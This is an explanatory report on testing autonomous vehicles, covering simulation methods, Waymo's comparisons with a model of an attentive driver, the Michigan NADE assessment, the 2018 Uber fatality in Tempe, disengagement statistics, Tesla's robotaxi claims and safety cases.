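Developers do most of their testing off public roads, where a crash doesn't endanger the public. The tests range from replaying recorded drives in simulation to staging emergencies on a closed track.

### Replays and scenario libraries

The simplest test is to replay recorded drives through new software. These open-loop tests use real sensor data and are easy to repeat after every change, but the recorded car doesn't follow the path the software proposes. If the software steers slightly too far left, the next frame puts the car back in the middle of the lane, so errors never build up. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car goes where the software steers it, and the next scene depends on the car's new position.

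A good replay score therefore doesn't guarantee good driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier work by Dauner and colleagues showing that errors in the proposed path do not predict closed-loop performance. Waymo researchers, however, found that within one family of network designs, replay errors and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as the team added data and computing power. The relation did not hold across different designs. Replay is thus reasonable for comparing successive versions of one model, but it is a poor basis for choosing between different models.

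Published benchmarks mix the two kinds of test. In the first version of NAVSIM, the software plans once and nothing reacts to it, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes it as open-loop despite its simulated scoring. Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop, with 220 routes and traffic that reacts. Even so, *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) questions whether its comfort score, which uses thresholds borrowed from other tests, still measures what it should. (A car that has got stuck gives a very smooth ride.)

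Most recorded driving is uneventful, so developers also build libraries of difficult situations. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, distinguish three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as "a car cuts in". A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 30 metres, and a concrete scenario fixes every value so that a computer can run it. Some rules are absolute; for example, the car fails if it causes a collision while everyone else behaves reasonably. Where even a good driver might crash, Myers and Saigol would instead limit how often severe outcomes occur.

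Showing that a vehicle meets those limits again requires proving a low rate. If the limit for a common scenario is one severe crash in 10 million runs, then by the 3/n rule the test needs about 30 million runs without one. That many runs are possible with a large computing budget, but the result applies to real traffic only if the runs contain the same mix of speeds, gaps and behaviour.

### Waymo's test against an attentive driver

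Waymo checks whether its software does at least as well as a computer model of a good human driver in the same emergency, so it doesn't have to set an acceptable rate. The model is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". No real driver performs like NIEON all the time, because everyone looks away from the road now and then.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) used the NIEON model to judge Waymo's software in reconstructed fatal crashes. When an emergency begins, NIEON takes over at the same speed and position as the Waymo car. Its response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes obvious, following a statistical model that Waymo fitted to recordings of human drivers. It then brakes, reaching a deceleration of 8.3 m/s² in just over a quarter of a second. From 30 mph it stops about 13 metres after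 it starts braking, and every extra tenth of a second of response time adds 1.3 metres to the total stopping distance. The simulation also tries braking while swerving left or right.

Waymo designed and ran the test, and all four authors worked there. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who would use the reconstructions or why. The crashes were among the 107 fatal ones in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. Scanlon and colleagues excluded those with missing records, unsuitable vehicles or roads that Waymo's service did not cover, leaving 72. They replaced one road user at a time with Waymo's software, which gave 91 simulations.

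In 52 simulations, the software replaced the person whose unexpected move had started the crash, and it avoided every collision. This is unsurprising, since the software drove normally and was unlikely to repeat the original driver's mistake. In the other 39, it replaced the person who had to respond to the unexpected move. It avoided 20 of those collisions by ordinary careful driving, such as slowing down early, and could do nothing about three in which another vehicle hit it from behind. The remaining 16 required an emergency manoeuvre.

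| Result in the 16 emergencies | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Serious-injury risk removed | 93% | 84% |

NIEON crashed in all four cases where Waymo's software crashed, and in two others. If they were equally good at avoiding collisions, both of the cases where they differed would favour the software a quarter of the time by chance. The injury estimates are more convincing. The software had the lower risk in all six cases where NIEON crashed, mainly because it reacted sooner.

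A more serious limitation is that the sample contains only crashes that human drivers failed to avoid, so it cannot include situations that people handle without thinking but that might confuse a neural network. The software is also old, since Waymo's own version of the study dates from 2022, although SAE published it in April 2026.

Waymo applies the same comparison to a much larger library of scenarios before it starts driverless service in a new area. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and central Phoenix, 48% of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo most often builds a scenario by staging a conflict on a track, recording the sensor data, and then changing the other road users' speeds or positions to make the conflict more urgent. It sorts the scenarios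 into 35 groups, and the software must match or beat NIEON on both collisions and serious injuries in each group, so good results with cars cannot make up for bad ones with cyclists. NIEON also responds faster in the pedestrian and cyclist groups, which raises the standard there.

Kusano and colleagues report that the software passed, but give no scores for the individual groups. A pass also doesn't imply any particular crash rate. The library concentrates on emergencies in which NIEON might or might not avoid a crash, and Waymo doesn't weight them by how often they happen. The library also excludes sensor failures and conflicts that the Waymo car starts, which other tests cover.

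### Making rare events common

Estimating a crash rate by simulating ordinary traffic uses nearly all the computing on uneventful driving. Importance sampling avoids this by making dangerous events much more common in the simulation than they really are, then giving each resulting crash correspondingly less weight.

Let p(x) be the natural probability of a situation x, and q(x) its probability in the test. After n simulated encounters, the estimated crash rate per encounter is:

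P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × I(xᵢ)

Here I(xᵢ) is 1 if the car crashed in encounter i and 0 if it did not. The ratio p/q is the weight.

Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is a very close cut-in, and the car crashes in 2% of these and never otherwise. The true rate is then 2 crashes per million encounters. With natural traffic, the tester would have to simulate 50 million encounters to see about 100 crashes, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of 10%. Instead, the tester makes half of the simulated encounters very close cut-ins.

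1. A run of 10,000 encounters includes about 5,000 close cut-ins, which produce about 100 crashes.
2. Each of these crashes has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002.
3. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or 2 per million.

This is as precise as the natural simulation but needs only one five-thousandth as many encounters. Reductions in practice can be similar. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) cites an earlier study in which importance sampling made lane-change tests 2,000 to 20,000 times faster.

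The estimate is wrong if p is wrong. If the tester's traffic data came from a quiet town, and close cut-ins in the city where the car will operate happen once in 2,500 encounters, the true rate is 8 per million. The simulation will still give 2 per million, and more runs will make that wrong answer look more precise. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) therefore requires simulated traffic to match the real distribution of behaviour, which is harder than making each driver look plausible. The weights also can't correct unrealistic behaviour within an encounter. If real drivers brake after cutting in and simulated ones don't, the 2% is wrong too.

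A hazard that the testers did not think to exaggerate causes a less obvious error. Suppose that in one encounter in a million a lorry reverses towards the car, and the car always hits it. The true crash rate in the original example rises from 2 to 3 per million. The test includes about 5,000 encounters drawn from ordinary traffic, so it has a 0.5% chance of including a reversing lorry. The estimate stays near 2 per million in 199 tests out of 200 and jumps to about 202 in the other, because the single lorry crash has a weight of 2. The method is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible tests is correct, but a tester who runs it once will almost certainly get an answer that is too low.

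Whole journeys are harder to weight than single encounters because the weight of a simulated drive is the product of the ratios for every choice that every altered vehicle makes. A hundred ratios of 1.1 multiply to nearly 14,000, and a hundred of 0.9 multiply to less than 0.00003, so a few drives could dominate the result. The naturalistic and adversarial driving environment (NADE) limits this variation by altering only the critical choices, as *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) explains.

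### The Michigan assessment

In October 2026, a University of Michigan team published an assessment that uses NADE and needs no access to the car's internal workings, so an outside body could run it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and *Part II* (2026) reports the results. The team tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system that many researchers use, in a simulation of Mcity, the university's test site.

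The first part, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving test with 14 skills. For each skill, the team used recorded human driving to judge how difficult different versions of the situation are. For cut-ins, it took 11,701 examples from a public dataset and rated each possible version by how hard the car would have to brake. The most difficult versions it used require more braking than 99% of the recorded cases. The team ran the software through every test case three times, and one collision was enough to fail the skill.

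Autoware passed six skills, including following another car and stopping at a red light. It failed these eight.

| Skill failed | Test cases | Share ending in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Responding to an oncoming vehicle that enters the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Responding to a left-turning vehicle | 99 | 56% |
| Responding to a vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
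| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Responding to a right-turning vehicle | 72 | 3% |
| Turning left across traffic | 91 | 3% |

A system gets the same "fail" verdict whether it hits most jaywalkers or very occasionally misjudges a left turn. Some cases require unusually hard braking, so an ordinary driver might well fail a skill or two. A system can also pass while driving oddly. According to Liu and colleagues, Autoware over-reacted to 81% of cut-ins.

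In the second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, the software drives complete laps of the simulated site in randomly generated traffic. The simulated drivers sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle, as people do. Liu and colleagues adjusted how often these lapses occur until the crashes resembled those in official records. At each moment, the simulator finds the vehicle most likely to cause a collision and makes its dangerous moves more common. Importance weights then correct the crash count for this change.

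Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware crashed an estimated 3.01 times per thousand miles, or once every 330 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash about three times per million miles, so Autoware's crash rate was roughly 1,000 times theirs. The laps also exposed three faults.

- When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular angle, Autoware planned a new path and then froze. Its developers fixed this after the team reported it.
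- When it had the right of way, it did not slow for aggressive drivers until they were already in its path.
- It stopped in the middle of a junction on a green light to let a car pass that was facing a red one, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights.

These results are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not match a system like Waymo's. The results are also older than their date suggests, since an earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), already described tests of the same system. The team also bypassed perception by giving Autoware the exact position of every object, so the crash rate does not account for anything its cameras and lidar would have missed.

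The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan records. The team treats this as confirmation that its traffic is realistic, but it had already tuned the drivers to match crash records. The match doesn't show how people would behave around a car that brakes for no visible reason. NADE also uses a model of human driving to decide which moves are dangerous, so the test makes situations that are difficult for a person common, but those that are difficult only for the software may stay rare.

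These weaknesses hardly matter when the result is a thousand times the human rate, but they would matter a great deal for a car close to the human rate, which is when a regulator would most want an answer.

### What a test track adds

On a track the sensors, brakes and tyres are real, but each run takes far longer than a simulation. The Michigan team drove a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving towards a robotic dummy car turning left and a dummy child crossing the road. The Tesla passed all ten runs, which is encouraging, but a car that fails 25% of the time would still pass ten independent runs about once in 18 attempts. The team also put Autoware in a Lincoln and let it drive the track alone while a computer fed it virtual traffic. Autoware crashed there too, for example into a virtual car that had run a red light.

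Waymo tested its car with standard tests from Euro NCAP, the European crash-rating programme, and NHTSA. Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, in *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, report that the tests often did not produce an emergency. In one, a child mannequin ran out from behind parked cars, but the car had already detected it and slowed down. The testers added more parked vehicles, blocked the view underneath them, and removed a junction from the car's map so that it would maintain its speed. In another test, they cut the gap left by a merging car from 7.5 metres to 3. The car made no contact in any run.

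The company concluded that such tests cannot be applied unchanged to driverless cars, and questioned whether adapting them is useful. It has an interest in avoiding a simple public rating, but its technical objection is fair, because a test designed to measure emergency braking doesn't measure it if the car sees the hazard early and slows down. Slowing early is still good driving, and a rating programme could give credit for it.

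Another weakness of fixed tests is that a manufacturer can tune its software to pass a known list and the software may still fail elsewhere, as Huang, Lam and Zhao (2017) warn in *Sequential Experimentation to Efficiently Test Automated Vehicles*. They propose choosing track runs one at a time, each time picking the run expected to most improve the estimate of crash risk. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) searched for failures in simulation, then reproduced the most informative ones on a track with a real autonomous vehicle. They found that simulation was effective for choosing which cases to run, and they used the track results to measure the gap between simulation and reality.

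### Where simulators go wrong

A simulated camera image may lack the glare, dirt or motion blur that makes a real one hard to interpret, in which case the perception system will perform better in simulation than on the road. It can also perform worse, because artificial textures that no real camera would record may cause errors. Waymo reduces this problem by building many scenarios from real sensor recordings, but it still needs synthetic data for high-speed conflicts and other situations that are too dangerous or impractical to stage.

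World models, a newer source of synthetic data, are networks that learn from recordings to generate what a car's sensors would detect next, given what the car does. Waymo (2026) built one on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. It produces camera and lidar data and can continue a real event in a way that never happened. A company spokeswoman told TTNews that it lets Waymo "explore situations that were never directly observed by our fleet". The output for such situations is hard to check because there is no recording to compare it with. For example, the water in a generated flood might look convincing but reflect laser pulses differently from real water.

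In *FlowSim*, Wu (2026) proposes a simulator that predicts the driving network's internal representation of the next scene instead of generating images. This saves computation and removes the mismatch between real and artificial images. The method suits tests of planning, but it can't be used to test whether the cameras and perception layers would recognise an unfamiliar object.

Simulated road users can behave unrealistically as well. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares generated crashes with real ones. Real drivers brake harder as a collision approaches, but simulated drivers in the scenarios from two existing generators, Strive and LD-scene, mostly keep accelerating. A developer relying on such scenarios would see crashes that real drivers would have prevented, and might make the car too timid in response. Simulated drivers who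 always give way are probably worse, because the software can learn to push into gaps that real people would not leave.

Scenario libraries have gaps too. Before launching in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo reviewed 419 collisions that its simulator predicted would have happened if test drivers had not taken over. The scenario library had no equivalent for 106 of them, about a quarter. Kusano and colleagues stress that the library covered most of the events and that Waymo added the missing ones. Still, that is a large share for a library this size, and 46 of the missing events involved something as ordinary as a vehicle leaving a parking space or driveway in an unexpected way.

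Those 106 scenarios then became part of the test. Waymo also runs the library on individual software changes during development, so engineers can see which scenarios a change fixes. After enough rounds, the score may reflect how well the software handles those scenarios more than how well it drives. Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse when the same simulator is used to train and test the software, because the software can learn to exploit the simulator's errors. Developers should therefore withhold some scenarios from the engineers and the training data, and replace them once their results have influenced the design. Random traffic, as in the Michigan laps, is harder to memorise, but software can still adapt to how the simulated drivers behave.

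### How well simulation predicts the road

Waymo checks its simulator before each new driverless launch by repeating about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests, and in most runs the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real one, because being ahead leaves it less time to stop. Kusano and colleagues report that the simulator is conservative in this sense. But the track tests use soft pedestrian and cyclist mannequins, because hitting a real car would be dangerous, so they don't check the simulator on collisions between vehicles.

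In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi ran six versions of its driving software in a world model, and their ranking matched the one from tests in real vehicles. The correlations between simulated and real results were −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking, presumably negative because a higher score in simulation goes with fewer failures in the car. With only six versions, the uncertainty is large. If the usual statistical assumptions hold, the 95% interval for the late-braking correlation runs from about −0.98 to −0.09.

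A developer can use a correct ranking to choose between versions, but not to judge whether any of them is safe enough. A simulator that showed a tenth of the true number of crashes for every version would still rank them correctly. The Xiaomi team also trains its driving software in a simulator based on its world model, so the correlation may not hold for versions trained there, which could have learned the model's quirks.

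Waymo's results allow a rough check on the absolute level of safety that simulation predicts. In simulations of the 36 Chandler crashes where the responding driver had some chance of avoiding a collision, Waymo's software removed an estimated 97% of the serious-injury risk, close to the 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes that Waymo reports on the road. The simulations correctly predicted a reduction, but the close match is partly luck, because the Chandler figure covers only crashes that humans had already had, while the road figure also includes any new ones that the software causes.

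A more demanding check would be for a developer to publish a predicted crash rate, with its margin of error, before launching in a city, and compare it with the actual rate a year later. Waymo's scenario library cannot produce this prediction because its scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur. The Michigan method could, if the developer had a good enough model of that city's traffic and let the software use its own sensors.

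## Testing on public roads with a human supervisor

Once software drives well in simulation, developers usually begin testing it on public roads with a trained operator in the driver's seat. Real traffic produces situations that nobody thought to simulate. Engineers can also check the simulator by rerunning a real drive in it and comparing the results. The drives supply training data as well. Nebot and Berrio Perez point out that the network can learn from each human correction without anyone labeling the video by hand.

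Having an operator lets a developer do all this with software that isn't yet safe enough to drive alone. This works only if the operator notices and corrects the software's mistakes, sometimes within a second or two.

### How companies run the tests

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group ran one of the best-documented test programmes in Tempe, Arizona, where one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the whole operation and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

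Uber had 40 test cars and 254 operators in Tempe. Applicants had to be at least 21, with one to three years of driving experience and a fairly clean record. Their training lasted at least three weeks and included closed-course practice with motorised pedestrian dummies. They also had to pass a written test and a driving test, and then drove on public roads with a mentor.

An operator could drive for up to ten hours a day, with a break after at most four and a half hours. Operators had to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. Any steering, braking or acceleration by the operator switched the software off. Uber banned phones, and a camera filmed the operator.

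Waymo's rules were similar. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports that the company chose operators with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving and continually monitored them for drowsiness. Uber's programme also looked respectable on paper.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car approached in the right-hand lane. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph. Its software detected her from about 350 feet away, 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, and the NTSB later reconstructed how the software had classified her.

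| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
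| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road. It also did not account for the possibility that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk.

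When the software finally recognised an emergency, it did nothing for one second. Uber had programmed this delay, called action suppression, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when it began. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

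Removing the delay alone would not have helped much. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but it limited how quickly the braking could build up. Based on the speeds the NTSB recorded, a car that started braking at once under both limits would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later allowed braking to build up four times as fast, which by the same calculation would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph.

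The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

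The operator, the only remaining safeguard, was streaming a television show on a phone. The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The last long glance began six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it. The operator steered 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

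### What the NTSB found about Uber

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against inattention had contributed, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly affected by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

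The division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Managers could have seen the phone use in its camera recordings, but they rarely checked them unless someone reported a problem. In the eleven months to February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, fired nine and retrained nine. Managers should have concluded from these cases that the problem was common. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber had given the operator a performance award a few months earlier.

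Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. A second person could also have noticed a hazard, or that their colleague was watching television.

Uber knew that jaywalkers were a hazard and trained its operators to expect them, but its software had no provision for them. Leaving a known hazard entirely to the operator can be reasonable in a test programme, but only if someone verifies that the operator is paying attention.

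Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

### Why better software can make supervision worse

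The NTSB cites research on aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring which consistently finds that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, so one person's carelessness with a phone is unlikely to explain the whole crash. People detect failures less well when failures are rare, so a more reliable system tends to have a less attentive supervisor.

Suppose that a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its operator catches 99% of them. One error in 100 gets through, so the car crashes every 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the software so that it makes an error only every 20,000 miles. An operator who drives 21,000 miles a year now sees about one error a year instead of one every two or three weeks. If the operator's catch rate falls to 70% as a result, the car crashes about every 67,000 miles, which is 50% more often than before the software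 improved.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a developer should tighten supervision as its software improves. Relaxing it is tempting because a second operator who hasn't had to act for months looks like a waste of money. Gaze monitoring helps, but it only detects where the eyes are pointing, and an operator can stare at the road while thinking about something else.

### What supervised miles leave out

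Even with perfect supervision, a supervised fleet's crash record would not show how safe the software is on its own. Operators prevent some crashes that the software would have had, but they can also cause crashes. In one of Uber's earlier incidents, an operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. A similar problem arises when ordinary drivers supervise. In July 2026, Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reported a crash that a simple count might wrongly attribute to the software, even though the driver had overridden it.

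Schwall and colleagues, all at Waymo, tried to remove the operator's influence by working out what would have happened without each takeover. They used data from 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with operators around Phoenix in 2019, plus 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020.

1. Run the software version that was in the car at the time from the moment of the takeover, using the recorded sensor data, to find out where it would have driven.
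2. Check whether that path overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user.
3. If it does, replace the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved.
4. If the two still touch, estimate how severe the impact would have been.

Waymo's cars had 20 actual contacts, and the simulations indicated that operators had prevented 27 more. In two of the actual contacts, the operator made the impact milder. Operators therefore prevented or softened 29 of the 47 contacts, which is the often-quoted 62%. They prevented 57% outright.

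Excluding the one contact in driverless operation, the supervised cars had 19 contacts, or about 3.1 per million miles. The estimate without operators, which includes simulated contacts, is 46, or about 7.5 per million. By this estimate, the raw record made the software look more than twice as safe as it was. Operators made about as much difference in the most serious cases, since five of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag happened only in simulation.

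Other people's mistakes played a part in nearly all the contacts, including all eight of the most serious. In one simulation, the Waymo car met a driver coming the wrong way at night, stopped in its lane, and was hit at 29 mph. The software would not be considered at fault, but a human operator actually avoided the collision. In four other simulations, the car slowed to turn right and another driver tried to pass on the right. A court might well blame the other driver each time, but four such cases suggest that something about how the car approached its turns encouraged the mistake.

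The 62% depends on Waymo's own model of how people react, which gives a single response to each situation. A real driver might have avoided some of the simulated collisions, or been looking elsewhere and caused others. The count also includes trivial contacts, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car, so it isn't comparable with police crash statistics. The driverless miles are too few to settle the matter, because one contact in 65,000 miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 86 per million miles.

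### Counting disengagements

A disengagement is any switch from automated to human control. For about a decade, companies testing in California had to report each year the disengagements in which the technology failed or safety required the operator to take over at once. Journalists turned the reports into league tables of miles per disengagement. The state's motor vehicle department has since moved to replace the yearly count with reports on more specific system failures. (The current permit rules belong with the decision to remove the driver.)

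Disengagement rates were always a poor way to compare companies, because each company judged for itself whether safety had required a takeover. Schwall and colleagues count every disengagement, whatever the reason, and find that more than 99.9% would have led to no contact. With 29 simulated contacts, that implies at least 29,000 disengagements, or about one every 210 miles. A company could honestly report either that rate or a much lower one that counts only the takeovers it considered necessary for safety.

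The choice of routes also distorts average miles per disengagement. A car might have one disengagement every 500 miles downtown and one every 20,000 miles in the suburbs. It would average one per 980 miles if half its driving were downtown, but one per 6,800 miles if only 5% were.

A more serious problem is that publicly ranking companies by disengagements rewards operators for waiting to take over. Taking over early, whenever the car seems hesitant, makes the company look worse than waiting another second to see whether the software recovers, although waiting may eventually lead to a crash. Disengagements are still useful inside a company for comparing two software versions on the same routes with the same instructions to operators, especially if engineers replay each disengagement to find out what it prevented.

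### Tesla's supervisors are its customers

Tesla has used its customers as supervisors on a much larger scale. It doesn't select the owners who supervise Full Self-Driving (FSD) the way Uber selected its operators, or limit how long they supervise. These owners have also paid for a product whose appeal is that it does the driving, so the NTSB's findings about inattention apply even more strongly to them.

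In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering 2.88 million Teslas with FSD. It had 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries, according to 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more deadly crashes, based on federal filings. The software being engaged does not mean it was at fault, and redactions in the records make it hard for outsiders to judge.

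Tesla maintains that cars using FSD have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. In the critical newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) disputes this. Motorhead counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026, against about 350 a year earlier, and argues that crashes grew faster than miles driven. Motorhead links the rise to more city driving, which went from 36% to 42% of FSD miles. That can't be the whole explanation, because airbag crashes on highways rose by 160% while highways' share of the miles fell.

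Neither side has shown how safe the software is. A rising crash rate is a bad sign, but it doesn't show that the cars are worse than human drivers on the same roads. Tesla's ninefold figure, even if correct, reflects the software together with a supervising driver who corrects it.

### From monitors to empty seats

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and an employee in each passenger seat. By July 2026, some cars were running without the employee. That month, Tesla's head of AI cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). "Notable" is not a category in crash statistics. Even if the phrase meant no serious injuries, the record would be very weak evidence of safety, because human drivers would average only 0.08 serious-injury crashes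 over that distance. A fleet ten times as dangerous would still have about a 45% chance of having none.

The distance has grown quickly since. Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* that Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised mile about six weeks later. On 2 December it claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, puts the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles and notes that the mileage may include supervised rides or earlier testing.

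The 10 million miles probably do include some supervised ones. Adding nine million unsupervised miles in three months would require an average of about 700,000 a week. In late October, Waymo was driving seven times as many miles a week nationally as Tesla's robotaxis (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*), which puts Tesla at around 600,000. Even if all 10 million miles had been unsupervised and free of serious injuries, they would fall short of the 14 million needed to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers at avoiding serious-injury crashes.

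On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards, including whether it had treated some of them as inapplicable (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). In October, NHTSA took up a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) so far lists only three videos and no crashes, and the agency has yet to decide whether to investigate further.

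Cybercabs had eight crashes in the two months after the launch, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). That count may overstate the danger. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of the crashes happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 km/h, and that the two with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver. Tesla's mileage total combines the Cybercab with the Model Y, so it cannot be used to calculate a crash rate for the Cybercab alone.

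Motorhead also finds five interventions by remote operators in the latest crash reports, and questions whether the service is Level 4. That depends on whether the operators only gave advice or steered the cars. If they steered, Tesla's "unsupervised" miles have the same problem as supervised ones, because a human may have prevented some crashes. Tesla could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing a list of every contact, the miles driven, and a replay of every human intervention, as Waymo did in 2020.

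## Deciding to remove the human driver

Before supervised testing ends, the company must decide that the car can drive without a human supervisor. It bases this decision on simulations, track tests and supervised miles, none of which shows directly how the car will drive alone. In most places a public authority must then agree. Both need a way to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, and the industry has largely settled on a document called a safety case.

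### One branch of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Other industries developed the idea, often after disasters such as the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo builds one for its robotaxis.

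The main claim is that the service poses no unreasonable risk. This is too broad to test directly, so the writers divide it into narrower claims. Waymo gives each of its test methods a branch with two sub-claims: that the pass mark is reasonable, and that credible evidence shows the software has reached it. The writers must also record each argument's limitations and the alternatives they rejected, with reasons.

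The branch below applies this approach to the test against NIEON, Waymo's model of an attentive driver. The evidence comes from Waymo's tests for San Francisco and central Phoenix, but the wording and the objection are illustrative.

| Part of the branch | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The software handles emergencies caused by other road users well enough to drive without a human. |
| Sub-claim about the pass mark | It is reasonable to require the software to match or beat NIEON in all 35 groups of scenarios, because no real driver is always as attentive as NIEON. |
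| Sub-claim about the evidence | The simulations are realistic and cover the emergencies the cars will meet. |
| Evidence | Results from more than 13,000 scenarios, track runs that check the simulator, and a review of 419 collisions that test drivers had apparently prevented. |
| Objection | The library had no equivalent for 106 of the 419 collisions. |
| Answer | Waymo added the missing scenarios. |

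The answer is incomplete because it closes only the gaps that Waymo found, and the next 419 collisions might reveal another hundred gaps. A fresh review would be more convincing. If the library lacked an equivalent for only five of the next 400 collisions, a reader would have good reason to think that few common emergencies were still missing.

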